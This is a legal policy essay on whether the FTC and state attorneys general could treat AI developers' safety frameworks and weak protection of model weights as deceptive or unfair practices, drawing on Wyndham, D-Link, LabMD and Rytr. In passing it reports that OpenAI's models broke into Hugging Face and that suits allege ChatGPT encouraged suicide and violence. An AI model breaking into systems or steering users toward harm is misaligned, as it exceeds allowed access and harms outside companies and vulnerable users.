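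A safety framework may refer to particular products, as Anthropic's February report does when it covers Claude Opus 4.6, and a developer has an economic interest in appearing safe. But a framework does not look like an advertisement, and the motive for writing one is not purely commercial, since some of the writers are worried about catastrophe.

A closer precedent is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which the California Supreme Court considered Nike's public defense of conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike had made its case in press releases and in letters to university presidents and athletic directors, whose institutions bought its products. The court held 4–3 that these statements were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to likely buyers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling on the question.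 The FTC could cite the California court's reasoning, but federal courts don't have to follow it.

California has since complicated the argument by requiring large developers to publish a framework. Anthropic says the framework it wrote to comply covers how it protects model weights. A developer can argue that a legally required document is not marketing, but the state doesn't dictate the facts in it, and the developer can still use it as marketing by sending it to customers. The dispute also matters less where state law forbids false safety statements to any audience.

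Courts can separate the parts of a mixed document. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises policy proposals on outside evaluators and on the pace of AI development. Those proposals are political speech, and the FTC should not judge them. But a statement that a second employee must approve access to model weights describes how the company operates, and a court could treat it as commercial speech even if it appears in the same document.

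Testimony to Congress differs from advertising because an executive who tells a Senate committee how the company secures its model weights is speaking to lawmakers, usually about what the law should be, and the First Amendment specifically protects the right to petition the government. Lying to Congress can be a crime, but the Justice Department prosecutes it, not the FTC. If the company later quoted the testimony in a sales brochure, the FTC could treat the brochure like any other advertisement.

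### Promises that a company withdraws

A developer can also keep its statements accurate by changing them. The FTC's main precedent on changed promises is its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading program. Gateway had told customers that it would not sell, rent or lend their personal information without explicit consent. It rented the information to marketers anyway, and later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this.

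The FTC charged that Gateway's original promise had been false while it was in effect, and that Gateway had acted deceptively by breaking its promise to notify customers of the change. It also charged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. Gateway settled, agreed not to make such retroactive changes without customers' consent, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

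Anthropic's change was much larger. Its earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safety and security measures, which could have meant pausing. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with a comprehensive rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), built around public goals and regular risk reports. Critics saw this as dropping the promise to pause unilaterally. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which it could do without any policy.

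Under the first Gateway charge, the FTC would have to show that Anthropic broke the old promise while it was in force, or never intended to keep it. Rewriting the promise isn't enough to prove either. The charge about notice doesn't fit well either, because Anthropic announced the new version, explained its reasons and kept the old versions online.

The policy's retroactive application is closer to the Gateway case. In the February report, Anthropic states that the new policy governs every model the report covers, even those first deployed under an earlier version. A business that signed a long contract because of the old promise now has a supplier that has dropped that promise. Its position resembles that of the Zoom customers whom Chopra wanted to release from their contracts. But Gateway's customers had handed over personal information and couldn't get it back, whereas most AI customers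 can leave. Anthropic also says that the substantially stronger protections for its ASL-3 models have not changed.

On the public facts, the FTC would probably lose a case based only on the withdrawal of the pause promise. It would have a better case against a developer that weakened its controls before its policy, or one that kept advertising a promise it had dropped. Such cases may become more likely as developers revise their policies more often. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework.

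### How states have used safety statements against OpenAI

State attorneys general have begun to treat AI safety statements as consumer claims. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight suits as separate but coordinated, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages.

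The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming, without basis, that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also dispute its claim that ChatGPT is generally "trustworthy and reliable". As evidence, they cite the age ratings OpenAI gave its app, a kind of statement parents see before a child installs an app.

The states also cite OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research to argue that the company created a false overall impression of safety. Neither describes a feature of ChatGPT, and few people are likely to have subscribed because of how OpenAI allocates its computing power. A pledge to secure model weights could similarly support a larger case, even if it would be too remote from customers to support a case alone.

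The states base their argument on harm to users. Bernard and Hendrix describe allegations that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, fed delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. None of the harms they list comes from stolen model weights. The states do raise computer security in another way, by citing OpenAI's admissions about an incident in which its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

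Other states have used consumer law in response to that break-in. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter from 15 states. In August, Alabama opened an investigation under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A security failure inside an AI laboratory thus led to a consumer protection inquiry, even though the immediate victim was another company.

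The eight states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had built parental controls and other protections for young users and would keep working with experts and the states.

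States can also seek money at a stage when the FTC usually cannot. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over similar concerns, wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A developer that made a false security pledge might therefore have more to fear at first from a state attorney general than from the FTC.

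## When weak security is unfair: the Wyndham case

When a company made no security promise, or one too vague to test, the FTC can instead accuse it of unfair practices. The agency began bringing unfairness cases over weak security in 2005, and nearly every company it accused settled. The hotel group Wyndham contested its case and lost in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware.

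### Three break-ins

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. Each hotel kept guests' names, addresses and card details on a computer system that Wyndham managed, and all the systems connected to Wyndham's network in Phoenix, Arizona. A hacker who got into one hotel could therefore try to reach the others.

In April 2008 hackers broke into the network of a Phoenix hotel and guessed logins and passwords until they controlled an administrator's account on Wyndham's network. They took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to an internet domain in Russia. Hackers got in again in March 2009 and copied about 50,000 people's card details from 39 hotels. Wyndham noticed two months later, after guests complained of fraudulent charges. It then found malware from the first attack on the systems of more than 30 hotels. In late 2009 hackers again used an administrator's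 account and took the card details of about 69,000 customers of 28 hotels. In January 2010 a credit card company told Wyndham about the break-in.

The FTC put the total at more than 619,000 consumers and at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. Card companies refund much of this kind of fraud, which may be why the FTC also alleged direct harm to guests, such as unreimbursed charges, lost access to credit, and time spent dealing with the fraud.

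The FTC blamed the break-ins on basic failures. Hotels stored card details in readable text. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", after the company that had developed the software. Wyndham had not used firewalls to separate the hotels' systems, its own network and the internet. It knowingly let one hotel connect to its network using an operating system that had not had a security update in more than three years. It also lacked an adequate list of the computers on its network, so it could not trace the source of at least one attack.

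The FTC sued Wyndham in June 2012 for both deception and unfairness. The deception charge concerned a privacy policy in which Wyndham claimed to use "industry standard practices", including encryption and firewalls. The trial court refused Wyndham's request to dismiss the case, and the Third Circuit then heard an early appeal on the unfairness charge alone. Judges at that stage assume the allegations are true, and Wyndham later settled, so the FTC never had to prove its account of the break-ins.

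### Whether the FTC had authority

Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimize the business itself. The Third Circuit found no reasoning or precedent to support this. Under ordinary negligence law, a crime does not excuse careless conduct if the danger of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A hotel company that leaves card numbers unprotected is careless because thieves want them. Wyndham did not claim that the break-ins were unforeseeable, and the court thought that such a claim would have been especially implausible for the second and third. This reasoning does not depend on who the criminal is, so it could extend to a state attacker that a company had good reason to expect.

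Wyndham also argued that if the FTC could regulate its data security, it could also regulate the locks on hotel room doors and sue supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The court called this argument alarmist and replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if it left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell.

Wyndham made a more serious argument based on three later statutes, in which Congress gave the FTC specific powers over credit data, financial institutions and children's websites. It asked why Congress would have granted these powers if the agency already had a general power over data security. The court answered that each statute added something. For example, all three required the FTC to write rules, and the financial statute covered access to records that could cause mere "inconvenience", a much lower bar than substantial injury.

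The ruling helps the FTC less against a company that made no promises. The FTC argued that Wyndham's guests could not reasonably avoid the injury, partly because the privacy policy had misled them, and the court found this plausible. The court noted that guests might have been unable to protect themselves even without the misleading policy, but it did not decide the point because neither side had raised it. The FTC would probably win on this point, because guests cannot check a hotel's data security.

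### Whether Wyndham had fair notice

Wyndham's other main argument was that the FTC had never told companies which security measures Section 5 required. It claimed a right to "ascertainable certainty", a strict standard that courts apply when they defer to an agency's interpretation of the law. But Wyndham had also argued, seven times by the court's count, that no FTC interpretation of the law on cybersecurity deserved deference. The Third Circuit therefore reasoned that if judges were interpreting the statute for themselves, Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended most deference to agencies' readings of statutes, so the stricter standard would probably be even harder to claim today.

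Fair notice is a low bar for a civil law that regulates business: the company need only have been able to reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. The court accepted that some cases would be borderline, but Wyndham's was not. The FTC had accused Wyndham of using no firewall at critical points and no encryption at all for some customer files, rather than of using weak ones. After the second break-in, the court said, the risk of liability should have been "painfully clear".

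The FTC had also published a guide for businesses in 2007 that recommended firewalls, strong passwords and a plan for responding to break-ins, though the guide did not say that Section 5 required any of them. The FTC's 2006 complaint against CardSystems, a card payment processor, listed security failures that each had a close parallel at Wyndham.

The judges were less impressed by the FTC's consent orders. Companies that sign them admit nothing, and the terms concern future conduct, so the orders were "of little use" for working out what the law already required. The judges also doubted that it was fair to expect businesses in 2008 to study FTC complaints. When they asked how a company would have known to look at them, the FTC's lawyer said only that a careful general counsel pays attention to what the FTC is doing.

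### Weighing harm against cost

The Third Circuit read the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis. On one side are the probability and expected size of the harms that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, given the company's level of security. On the other are the costs to consumers if the company invests in something stronger. The court gave no formula and said that other factors could matter too, but the core of the idea fits in one line. Security is unreasonably weak if

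*p₁L₁ − p₂L₂ > C*

*p₁* is the probability of a harmful break-in under the present security, and *L₁* is the harm it would do to consumers. *p₂* and *L₂* are the same quantities under the stronger security, and *C* is what the improvement would cost consumers, for example through higher room prices.

Wyndham's case is easy to decide on these terms. Suppose that in 2008 the chance of losing $10.6 million to fraud was only one in ten, and that better security would have prevented the entire loss. The expected saving would then have been $1.06 million, or about $12,000 for each of the 90 hotels, while changing a password from "micros" to something harder to guess would have cost almost nothing.

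The formula counts harm to consumers but not the company's own losses from a theft, which makes it awkward to apply to stolen model weights. Its probabilities have to be estimates of the risk before the break-in, since otherwise every successful attack would prove that the victim's security had been unreasonable. The court did not decide whether Wyndham's security failed the test, because neither side had briefed the question.

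### How the FTC shows that a failure was unreasonable

The FTC rarely attaches numbers to these quantities. Its complaints instead rely on a few kinds of evidence, which DFRLab identified in its study.

Public warnings and earlier attacks help the FTC argue that a company should have seen the danger. In its case against the clothing company Guess, it noted that experts had warned about attacks on web applications since at least 1997 and that reports of successful attacks had followed in 2000. It said in its case against the publisher Reed Elsevier that security professionals had warned about weak passwords since the late 1990s. The FTC referred to security experts or professionals in at least five other complaints. It also cited a string of incidents since 2013 in its case against Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace. In those incidents, companies had left passwords and access keys in their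 code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software.

The FTC also cites its own past cases. In its 2022 complaint against Drizly, it pointed out that its 2018 complaint against Uber had already described the same mistakes. The Third Circuit had accepted that published complaints could help put other companies on notice, so each one makes the next case a little easier for the FTC.

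The calculation also includes the cost of better security, which is low if a cheap fix is available. The camera seller TRENDnet failed to encrypt customers' login details, and the FTC noted that free software for encrypting them had existed since 2008. A company that could have used free software can hardly argue that better security would have raised its prices.

The failures that recur most are ones for which this evidence is easy to find. DFRLab counted nine complaints about SQL injection, an old trick in which an attacker types database commands into a website's input boxes. Eleven complaints cite a lack of testing or auditing, ten cite weak passwords, and five cite late or missing software updates. (The study's total of seventeen for well-known or foreseeable weaknesses is uncertain, because its footnote names only fourteen complaints.)

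The standard also changes as expert opinion does. Between 2008 and 2011, the FTC faulted four companies for not making people change their passwords regularly. In 2016 it published a post questioning the practice, because research suggested that forced changes did not improve security, and it has not made the accusation since. In its complaints, the FTC has treated a missing second login factor as unreasonable only since 2022. This flexibility is sensible, but the FTC would have much less to cite against a company that was breached by a new kind of attack, or one that lacked a defense few others had built. Courts have also rarely tested these arguments.

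### D-Link and the missing injury

The FTC had more difficulty when it could not identify any victims. In 2017 it sued D-Link Systems, the US arm of a Taiwanese maker of routers and internet-connected cameras. D-Link had advertised "the best possible encryption", but the FTC alleged that its camera software had a built-in login with "guest" as both user name and password, and that its mobile app stored users' login details in readable text. The FTC brought five counts of deception and one of unfairness. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen voted against the complaint, according to WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC’s “Unfairness” Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer*.

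Judge James Donato ruled on D-Link's motion to dismiss in September 2017. As the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2017) explains, he rejected the arguments about authority and fair notice that Wyndham had also made. He let three deception counts go ahead but dismissed the other two because most of the advertisements the FTC relied on had no dates, and the one brochure that was specific enough made no claim about digital security.

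He also dismissed the unfairness count, because the FTC had alleged neither an actual injury nor facts that made one likely. At best, he wrote, it had shown "a mere possibility of injury". *Judge dismisses ‘unfairness’ allegations citing complete lack of consumer harm*, a press release from the Cause of Action Institute, which represented D-Link, quotes his statement that the FTC had not identified one compromised camera, or one customer who had suffered "even simple annoyance and inconvenience". Wyndham's guests, by contrast, had fraudulent charges on their cards.

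This is a demanding standard for a product like a camera. Someone who logs in as "guest" and watches a stranger's living room may leave no sign the owner would notice, so a lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none. But the FTC could have offered other evidence, for example that hackers were searching for these devices or had broken into similar ones.

Donato suggested that the FTC could instead tie the unfairness count to D-Link's advertising and argue that customers had paid for a device less secure than promised. He thought this "would likely be in the ballpark" of a substantial injury. The FTC did not amend its complaint, according to the legal news site JD Supra. It may have decided that an unfairness count that depended on false advertising would add little to its remaining deception counts.

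Those counts were enough to get a settlement. In July 2019 D-Link agreed to run a software security program for 20 years, with outside assessments for ten of them. The FTC required it to test products before release, update their software automatically and accept reports of flaws from researchers. D-Link Systems (2019) stressed that the order did not find the company liable for anything. The FTC obtained the order despite losing its unfairness count because D-Link had made promises about security. The same ruling could have ended a case against a manufacturer that had made no such promises.

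### How likely is "likely"?

The statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury, so the FTC can sometimes act before consumers are harmed. Courts have not settled how probable the injury must be.

The fullest argument about this came in the case of LabMD, a medical testing company. A file with information on 9,300 patients was available on a file-sharing network, but the only outsider known to have opened it was a security company, Tiversa, which then offered to fix the problem for a fee. An administrative law judge ruled that "likely" meant probable and dismissed the case. The FTC's commissioners overruled him in 2016. According to WSGR Data Advisor, they held that a "significant risk" was enough, and that the FTC should judge the risk at the time of the practice, whatever happened later. According to DFRLab, they also treated the exposure of the patients' information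 as a harm in itself, even if it never led to identity theft.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, doubted both positions when it suspended the FTC's order during LabMD's appeal. According to JD Supra's account, the judges questioned whether a low-probability injury could be "likely" and whether intangible harms counted. But in 2018 the court struck down the order as too vague and left both questions open.

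WSGR Data Advisor argues that the D-Link ruling may not conflict with the commissioners' standard. The commissioners decided the LabMD case on a full record with expert findings, whereas Donato had only a complaint. On that view, the FTC should bring cases about risk in its own tribunal, where it can develop the evidence before a federal judge sees it. That only postpones the difficulty, since a company that loses there can appeal to a federal court, as LabMD did.

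The disagreement matters most for harms that are improbable but very large. In a pure cost-benefit analysis, a 1% chance of $1 billion in harm to consumers counts the same as a certain loss of $10 million. If "likely" means probable, the 1% chance doesn't qualify for that analysis, however large the harm. The commissioners' "significant risk" standard falls in between, and they set no percentage. The Third Circuit did not have to choose among these readings, because thieves had already used the card numbers of Wyndham's guests.

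## Whether the theft of model weights fits the unfairness test

The hackers who broke into Wyndham's network took guests' card details, and the guests faced the fraudulent charges. A thief who copies model weights takes the developer's own property, and any harm to the public comes later, from what the thief or a later buyer does with the model.

Suppose a developer protects its weights poorly and has made no promise about their security. A foreign intelligence service copies the weights, and one of its contractors sells a copy to a criminal gang. A year later the gang uses the model to break into American banks and empty customers' accounts. To win an unfairness case, the FTC would have to show that the developer's weak security was unfair to people who may never have used its product.

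### Injury to people who are not customers

Losing one's savings is plainly a substantial injury. It is less clear that the loss counts when the victims never dealt with the developer, but the statute protects "consumers", a broader word than "customers". LabMD tested samples for doctors, so many of the patients whose records it exposed had probably never chosen the company. In its 1980 policy statement, the FTC cited a settlement with Philip Morris, which had given out free razor blades in a way that could let small children get them, though the children had bought nothing. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld an unfairness ruling against Neovi, whose website let users create checks without properly confirming that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used the site to take money from strangers.

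The bank customers in the example should therefore count. Other uses of a stolen model would be harder to fit within the unfairness test. If a foreign army used it to plan operations, the consequences could be much worse than bank fraud, but the FTC would struggle to describe them as an injury to consumers.

The FTC might also rely on its rule that a small harm to many people can be substantial. After a theft, banks might spend more on security and pass the cost on to customers. If 300 million people each lost one dollar, the total would be $300 million, but the FTC would need evidence that they had lost it.

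The FTC could instead try to price the added risk by asking people what they would pay to avoid it. *Measuring Costs and Benefits of Privacy Controls* (Cordes and Pérez, 2018) describes an experiment that shows how unreliable such prices can be. Researchers gave some shoppers a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous, and more than half refused an extra $2 to have their purchases tracked. Others started with a tracked $12 card, and over 90% refused to give up $2 for anonymity. The value people placed on privacy depended heavily on which card they already had. A survey about foreign spies stealing a model the respondents have never used would probably be even less reliable.

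Fear of misuse alone would not meet the unfairness test, since the FTC said in 1980 that emotional impact ordinarily doesn't make a practice unfair. Before anyone misuses the stolen weights, the FTC's best argument is that weak security creates a significant risk of concrete harm. Money stolen from a bank account would count as concrete harm, so the dispute would be over whether the risk is significant or merely speculative.

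### The chain from theft to harm

For model weights, the FTC would need almost exactly the argument its commissioners made against LabMD, that a large potential injury can make a practice unfair even if the injury has a low probability. The Eleventh Circuit was unconvinced in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), writing that it did "not read the word 'likely' to include something that has a low likelihood".

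That ruling was preliminary, and LabMD only had to show that it had raised a serious legal question. But the judges doubted the FTC's reading even though courts still deferred to agencies at the time, so the FTC would be in a weaker position now.

The Eleventh Circuit also thought it improbable that someone had downloaded the patients' file years earlier, left it unused, and would suddenly misuse it while the appeal was pending. The lack of visible misuse is less reassuring with model weights, because a government might use a stolen model in secret. But a stolen model becomes outdated, and a thief who waits two years to use it may find it no better than models anyone can download for free.

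If the gang has already robbed the banks, the FTC no longer has to predict harm, but it does have to prove that the developer's weak security caused it. A crime by someone else does not automatically excuse the company, as the Wyndham and Neovi cases show. In those cases, though, the same criminals who exploited the company's weakness took consumers' money or card details. In the example, the FTC has to trace the harm from the bank customers back to the developer through a gang, a corrupt contractor and an intelligence service, each of which made its own decision. Each additional decision makes it harder to argue that the developer should have foreseen the harm.

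The developer would also cite the FTC's reversal in its case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. In 2024 the FTC charged that the tool could produce fake consumer reviews in bulk, and Rytr agreed to stop offering that service. The commissioners later voted 2–0 to withdraw the settlement. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explained that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but the complaint had not alleged that anyone published them and so had shown neither an actual nor a likely injury. The order also stated that a company supplying a tool with legitimate uses is responsible for a customer's deception only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the tool to deceive.

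Rytr was selling its tool to customers, whereas the FTC would accuse an AI developer of failing to guard a tool it never meant to hand over. A frontier developer could hardly call theft unforeseeable when its own safety policies discuss potential thieves. But it could expect someone to steal the weights without expecting a bank-robbing gang to end up with them.

The FTC would also have to prove that the gang used the stolen model and that using it increased the victims' losses. If the gang could have caused the same losses with a free model, the developer's weak security did not increase them.

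### What the public can avoid

The public has no practical way to avoid this injury. A hotel guest can at least choose another hotel, but someone who has never used the developer's model can't protect a bank account by switching to a competitor. Strong passwords help little if attackers get in through the bank itself.

The FTC should win on this element because the statute requires only that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. A developer might object that the element assumes a purchase. The FTC said in 1980 that its unfairness cases mostly stop sellers from creating or exploiting obstacles to consumers' free choices. A bystander to a weight theft has made no choice that the developer could interfere with, and the injury looks more like pollution than a bad bargain. The objection has some force as a description of the FTC's usual cases, but the statute does not require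 a purchase.

### What stronger security costs

The FTC must also consider the benefits of the developer's current practice, such as lower prices and earlier releases. The size of these benefits depends on which attackers the developer should have stopped. Replacing a default password would not raise prices or delay releases, but defenses against the most capable governments, at the top of RAND's scale, could do both. Nobody has yet shown that those defenses would work.

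Effects on competition also count under the unfairness test. If only the two or three richest developers could afford such defenses, requiring them might drive smaller developers out of the market.

The FTC would need evidence for its side of the cost-benefit comparison. In the Rytr order, it criticized its own earlier complaint for asserting, without even qualitative evidence, that the review service had little or no legitimate use. It added that consumers benefit from new tools even though almost all tools can be used illegally. A complaint that asserted without evidence that state-level security is worth its cost would have the same weakness.

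### A worked example

The cost-benefit reading of the test from the Wyndham case can be adapted to model weights by splitting the probability of harm into two parts. Stronger security is worth its cost to consumers if

*(t₁ − t₂) × m × L > C*

Every number below is an assumption chosen to show how the calculation works, not an estimate.

- *t₁*, the chance of a theft in any one year under present security, is 5%.
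- *t₂*, the same chance under stronger security, is 1%.
- *m*, the chance that a theft leads to serious misuse against consumers, is 10%.
- *L*, the consumer losses from that misuse beyond what criminals could cause with free models, is $50 billion.
- *C*, what the stronger security costs consumers through higher prices, is $150 million a year.

The expected saving is 0.04 × 0.10 × $50 billion, or $200 million a year. That is more than the $150 million cost, so on these numbers the present security is unreasonably weak.

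The least certain input is probably *m*, because it depends on what an unknown thief wants and whether the model reaches anyone else. The result flips when *m* falls below 7.5%:

| Chance that a theft leads to misuse (*m*) | Expected saving per year | Worth $150 million? | Yearly chance of harm under present security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | No | 0.05% |
| 5% | $100 million | No | 0.25% |
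| 10% | $200 million | Yes | 0.5% |
| 50% | $1 billion | Yes | 2.5% |

The FTC's expert could defend an estimate of 10% and the developer's expert an estimate of 5%, and a judge would have little basis for choosing between them.

The answer also changes if free models improve until the stolen one adds only $20 billion in losses, because the saving at 10% drops to $80 million. The table also leaves out the cost of delay. If stronger security holds back each year's new model by three months, and 20 million subscribers would each have valued it at an extra $5 a month, the delay costs them $300 million. The total cost is then $450 million a year, and the chance of misuse would have to exceed 22.5% to justify the stronger security.

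The calculation is much easier if the fix costs almost nothing. If the weights are protected by a guessable password, for example, *C* is close to zero and every row of the table favors the FTC.

Even with a good economic argument, the FTC would fail on every row if courts read "likely" as probable, because the yearly chance of harm in the last column is at most 2.5%. Counting several years together doesn't help much, because at 0.5% a year the chance of harm over a decade is still only about 5%.

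### National security and public policy

National security is the most obvious reason to keep model weights away from foreign governments, but the 1994 text bars the FTC from making public policy the main basis of an unfairness case. A complaint based on the military advantage a rival country would gain from a theft would not show what consumers lost.

In its 1980 statement, the FTC still held that a sufficiently clear public policy could settle the question of injury by itself. For example, it had ruled against a mail-order firm for suing customers in courts that were unreasonably hard for them to reach, by analogy with the constitutional right to due process. Under the 1994 text, the FTC can no longer rely on public policy in this way.

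Policy can still support other evidence. If Congress required developers to protect their weights because theft exposes Americans to cyberattacks, the FTC could cite that law to help show that theft harms consumers. But under the 1980 statement, a policy the FTC relies on heavily should come from a formal source, such as a statute or court decision, rather than "the general sense of the national values". It should also be widely shared, not the decision of a single state. California's law on safety frameworks would therefore provide limited support by itself.

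In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation", and the FTC cited that plan when it withdrew the Rytr order. A developer could cite the same plan against a costly new security requirement.

The FTC has also declined to act on public policy where other bodies were better placed to judge the danger. It turned down a petition for fuller disclosure of the propellants in aerosol cans because scientific and legislative bodies with more suitable expertise were already studying the safety of fluorocarbons. Those gases were suspected of damaging the ozone layer, so the people at risk included many who had never bought an aerosol can. The theft of model weights is closely similar, since the FTC is unlikely to know more than the intelligence agencies about what a foreign government would do with a stolen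 model.

### Narrower cases

The FTC would have an easier case if the thief also took customer data. A developer's servers may hold conversations about customers' health, finances or business plans. If criminals used those conversations for fraud or blackmail, the FTC could bring a fairly ordinary data security case, and the resulting order could cover systems that also protect the weights. The FTC would still want evidence of concrete harm, because the Eleventh Circuit doubted that the exposure of patients' records alone was enough.

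The FTC's current leadership also seems to want such evidence. In *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, Mufarrige (2025), director of the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said his staff were working with its economists on evidence of concrete financial injury. He was open to a broader view of harm in areas such as children's privacy, precise location data and intimate images. Some stolen conversations would fall into those categories, but model weights would not.

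A stolen model used for consumer fraud is the other promising case. Suppose a thief sells access to the model, and scammers use it to impersonate victims' relatives. The victims lose money, and records seized from the seller might show which model the scammers used. The FTC's position would be stronger if the developer knew about the sales and didn't fix the weakness the thief had exploited before it could expose the next model. A second theft would then be easy to foresee, much as Wyndham's later break-ins were.

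Neither case would do much about a government that takes only the weights and keeps them to itself.

### Whether to stretch the test

The best argument for a broader reading is that developers do not bear all the losses from a theft. A developer loses business if a competitor gets its model, so it will spend money to prevent that, but it doesn't bear the loss if someone uses the stolen model to empty a stranger's bank account. It will therefore tend to spend less on security than would be best for the public. Congress deliberately left "unfair" open so that the FTC could deal with practices nobody had foreseen, and weak security for model weights fits that description well.

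Recent events have also made the danger less speculative. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) concluded that what happens inside frontier AI companies now affects everyone outside them. Expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack, according to *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026), an article for the research organization Epoch AI. A thief could run a model with similar abilities without the developer's monitoring.

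But this evidence shows what models can do, and the calculation above depends on how often thieves will use them that way. The Hugging Face incident involved a developer's own models, not stolen ones. RAND's count of one or two leaked frontier models is far too small to yield a rate of misuse. Misuse of openly released models could in principle provide better evidence, since anyone can download them, but investigators often can't tell which model a criminal used or whether it made the crime possible. Any current figure for the consumer losses caused by stolen or open weights would be mostly guesswork.

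Some developers publish their model weights, and the FTC does not treat publication as unfair in itself. To bring an unfairness claim over stolen weights, it would also have to explain why carelessly losing a model is unfair to the public when giving away a similar one is not. It could answer that the stolen model is more capable than anything available for free, but that might be true for only a short time.

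The FTC's recent statements could support either answer. Mufarrige, who was giving his own views, said the agency should use Section 5 only where a practice undermines consumer choice or where empirical evidence satisfies the balancing test. A case about weights alone would have trouble meeting either condition. Since then, the agency has paid much closer attention to AI companies' security. In October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI about possible consumer protection violations, as a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents and safeguards. It also reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had echoed the view that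 companies shouldn't release AI systems that aren't safe. A theft puts a model into use with no safeguards, so he might see weak protection of weights as a related problem.

The FTC would still take a considerable risk by bringing a case before anyone had misused the stolen weights. If it lost, an appeals court might adopt the strict reading of "likely" in a final ruling, which would also make ordinary cases about exposed customer data harder to win. It would do better to wait for a theft that led to traceable fraud, preferably one that a cheap fix would have prevented. State attackers are the least likely to provide such a case, because they can keep a stolen model secret, may use it for purposes unrelated to consumers, and cost the most to keep out.

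## How cases begin, and why state intrusions may never start one

The FTC does not inspect companies' computers, so someone has to tell it about a theft before it can apply either legal test. Outside a few fields such as finance and health apps, no federal rule requires a company to report a break-in to the FTC.

### How the FTC hears about weak security

Many cases start with a letter to customers. California's breach notification law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. These laws make a company tell people when an intruder has taken certain personal information, typically a name together with a Social Security, driver's license or bank account number. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint wrote to about 35,000 Californians whose records had gone to criminals. Officials elsewhere demanded letters for their own residents, the story became national news, and within a year ChoicePoint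 had agreed to pay $15 million to settle an FTC case. (It had to pay because part of the case rested on the credit reporting law, which carries fines.)

Press reports can also start a case or revive one. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2018), the FTC announced it was reopening its investigation of Facebook when the press reported on Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. Advocacy groups file formal complaints, as EPIC did about Zoom. Security researchers publish the flaws they find or write to the agency. Insiders sometimes come forward, as Twitter's former security chief did in 2022.

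Competitors and firms with something to sell can also complain. Tiversa, the security company that had found LabMD's patient file, passed information about the file to the FTC after LabMD declined to buy its services. An AI developer would have a similar motive to question a rival's security claims, but it would rarely know about an intrusion into the rival's network.

### Cases without a breach

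The FTC can bring a data-security case without a breach. One of its first, in 2002, concerned Microsoft's Passport, a service that let people sign in to many websites with one password and store their card details for online shopping. A group of consumer organizations led by EPIC had complained about Passport the year before. The FTC charged that Microsoft's security fell short of its promises because the company lacked reasonable procedures to prevent and detect intrusions and to keep the records needed to investigate them. The FTC did not allege that anyone had broken in, and its chairman, Timothy Muris, said the agency would not wait for a known breach before acting. Microsoft accepted a twenty-year order.

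In 2014 the FTC settled with Fandango, which sells movie tickets, and Credit Karma, which shows people their credit scores. Both companies' phone apps failed to check that they were connected to the company's real server, so someone on the same café Wi-Fi could have intercepted card or Social Security numbers. The FTC did not allege that anyone had. DFRLab lists both among the companies the FTC faulted for not running penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in.

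A researcher had warned Fandango about the flaw in December 2012 through its customer service page. The message contained the word "password", so the system replied with password-reset instructions and marked the matter resolved. Fandango is one of five companies in DFRLab's study that the FTC criticized for having no proper way to receive such warnings. A researcher whose warning was ignored can therefore give the FTC both a tip and some of the evidence for a case.

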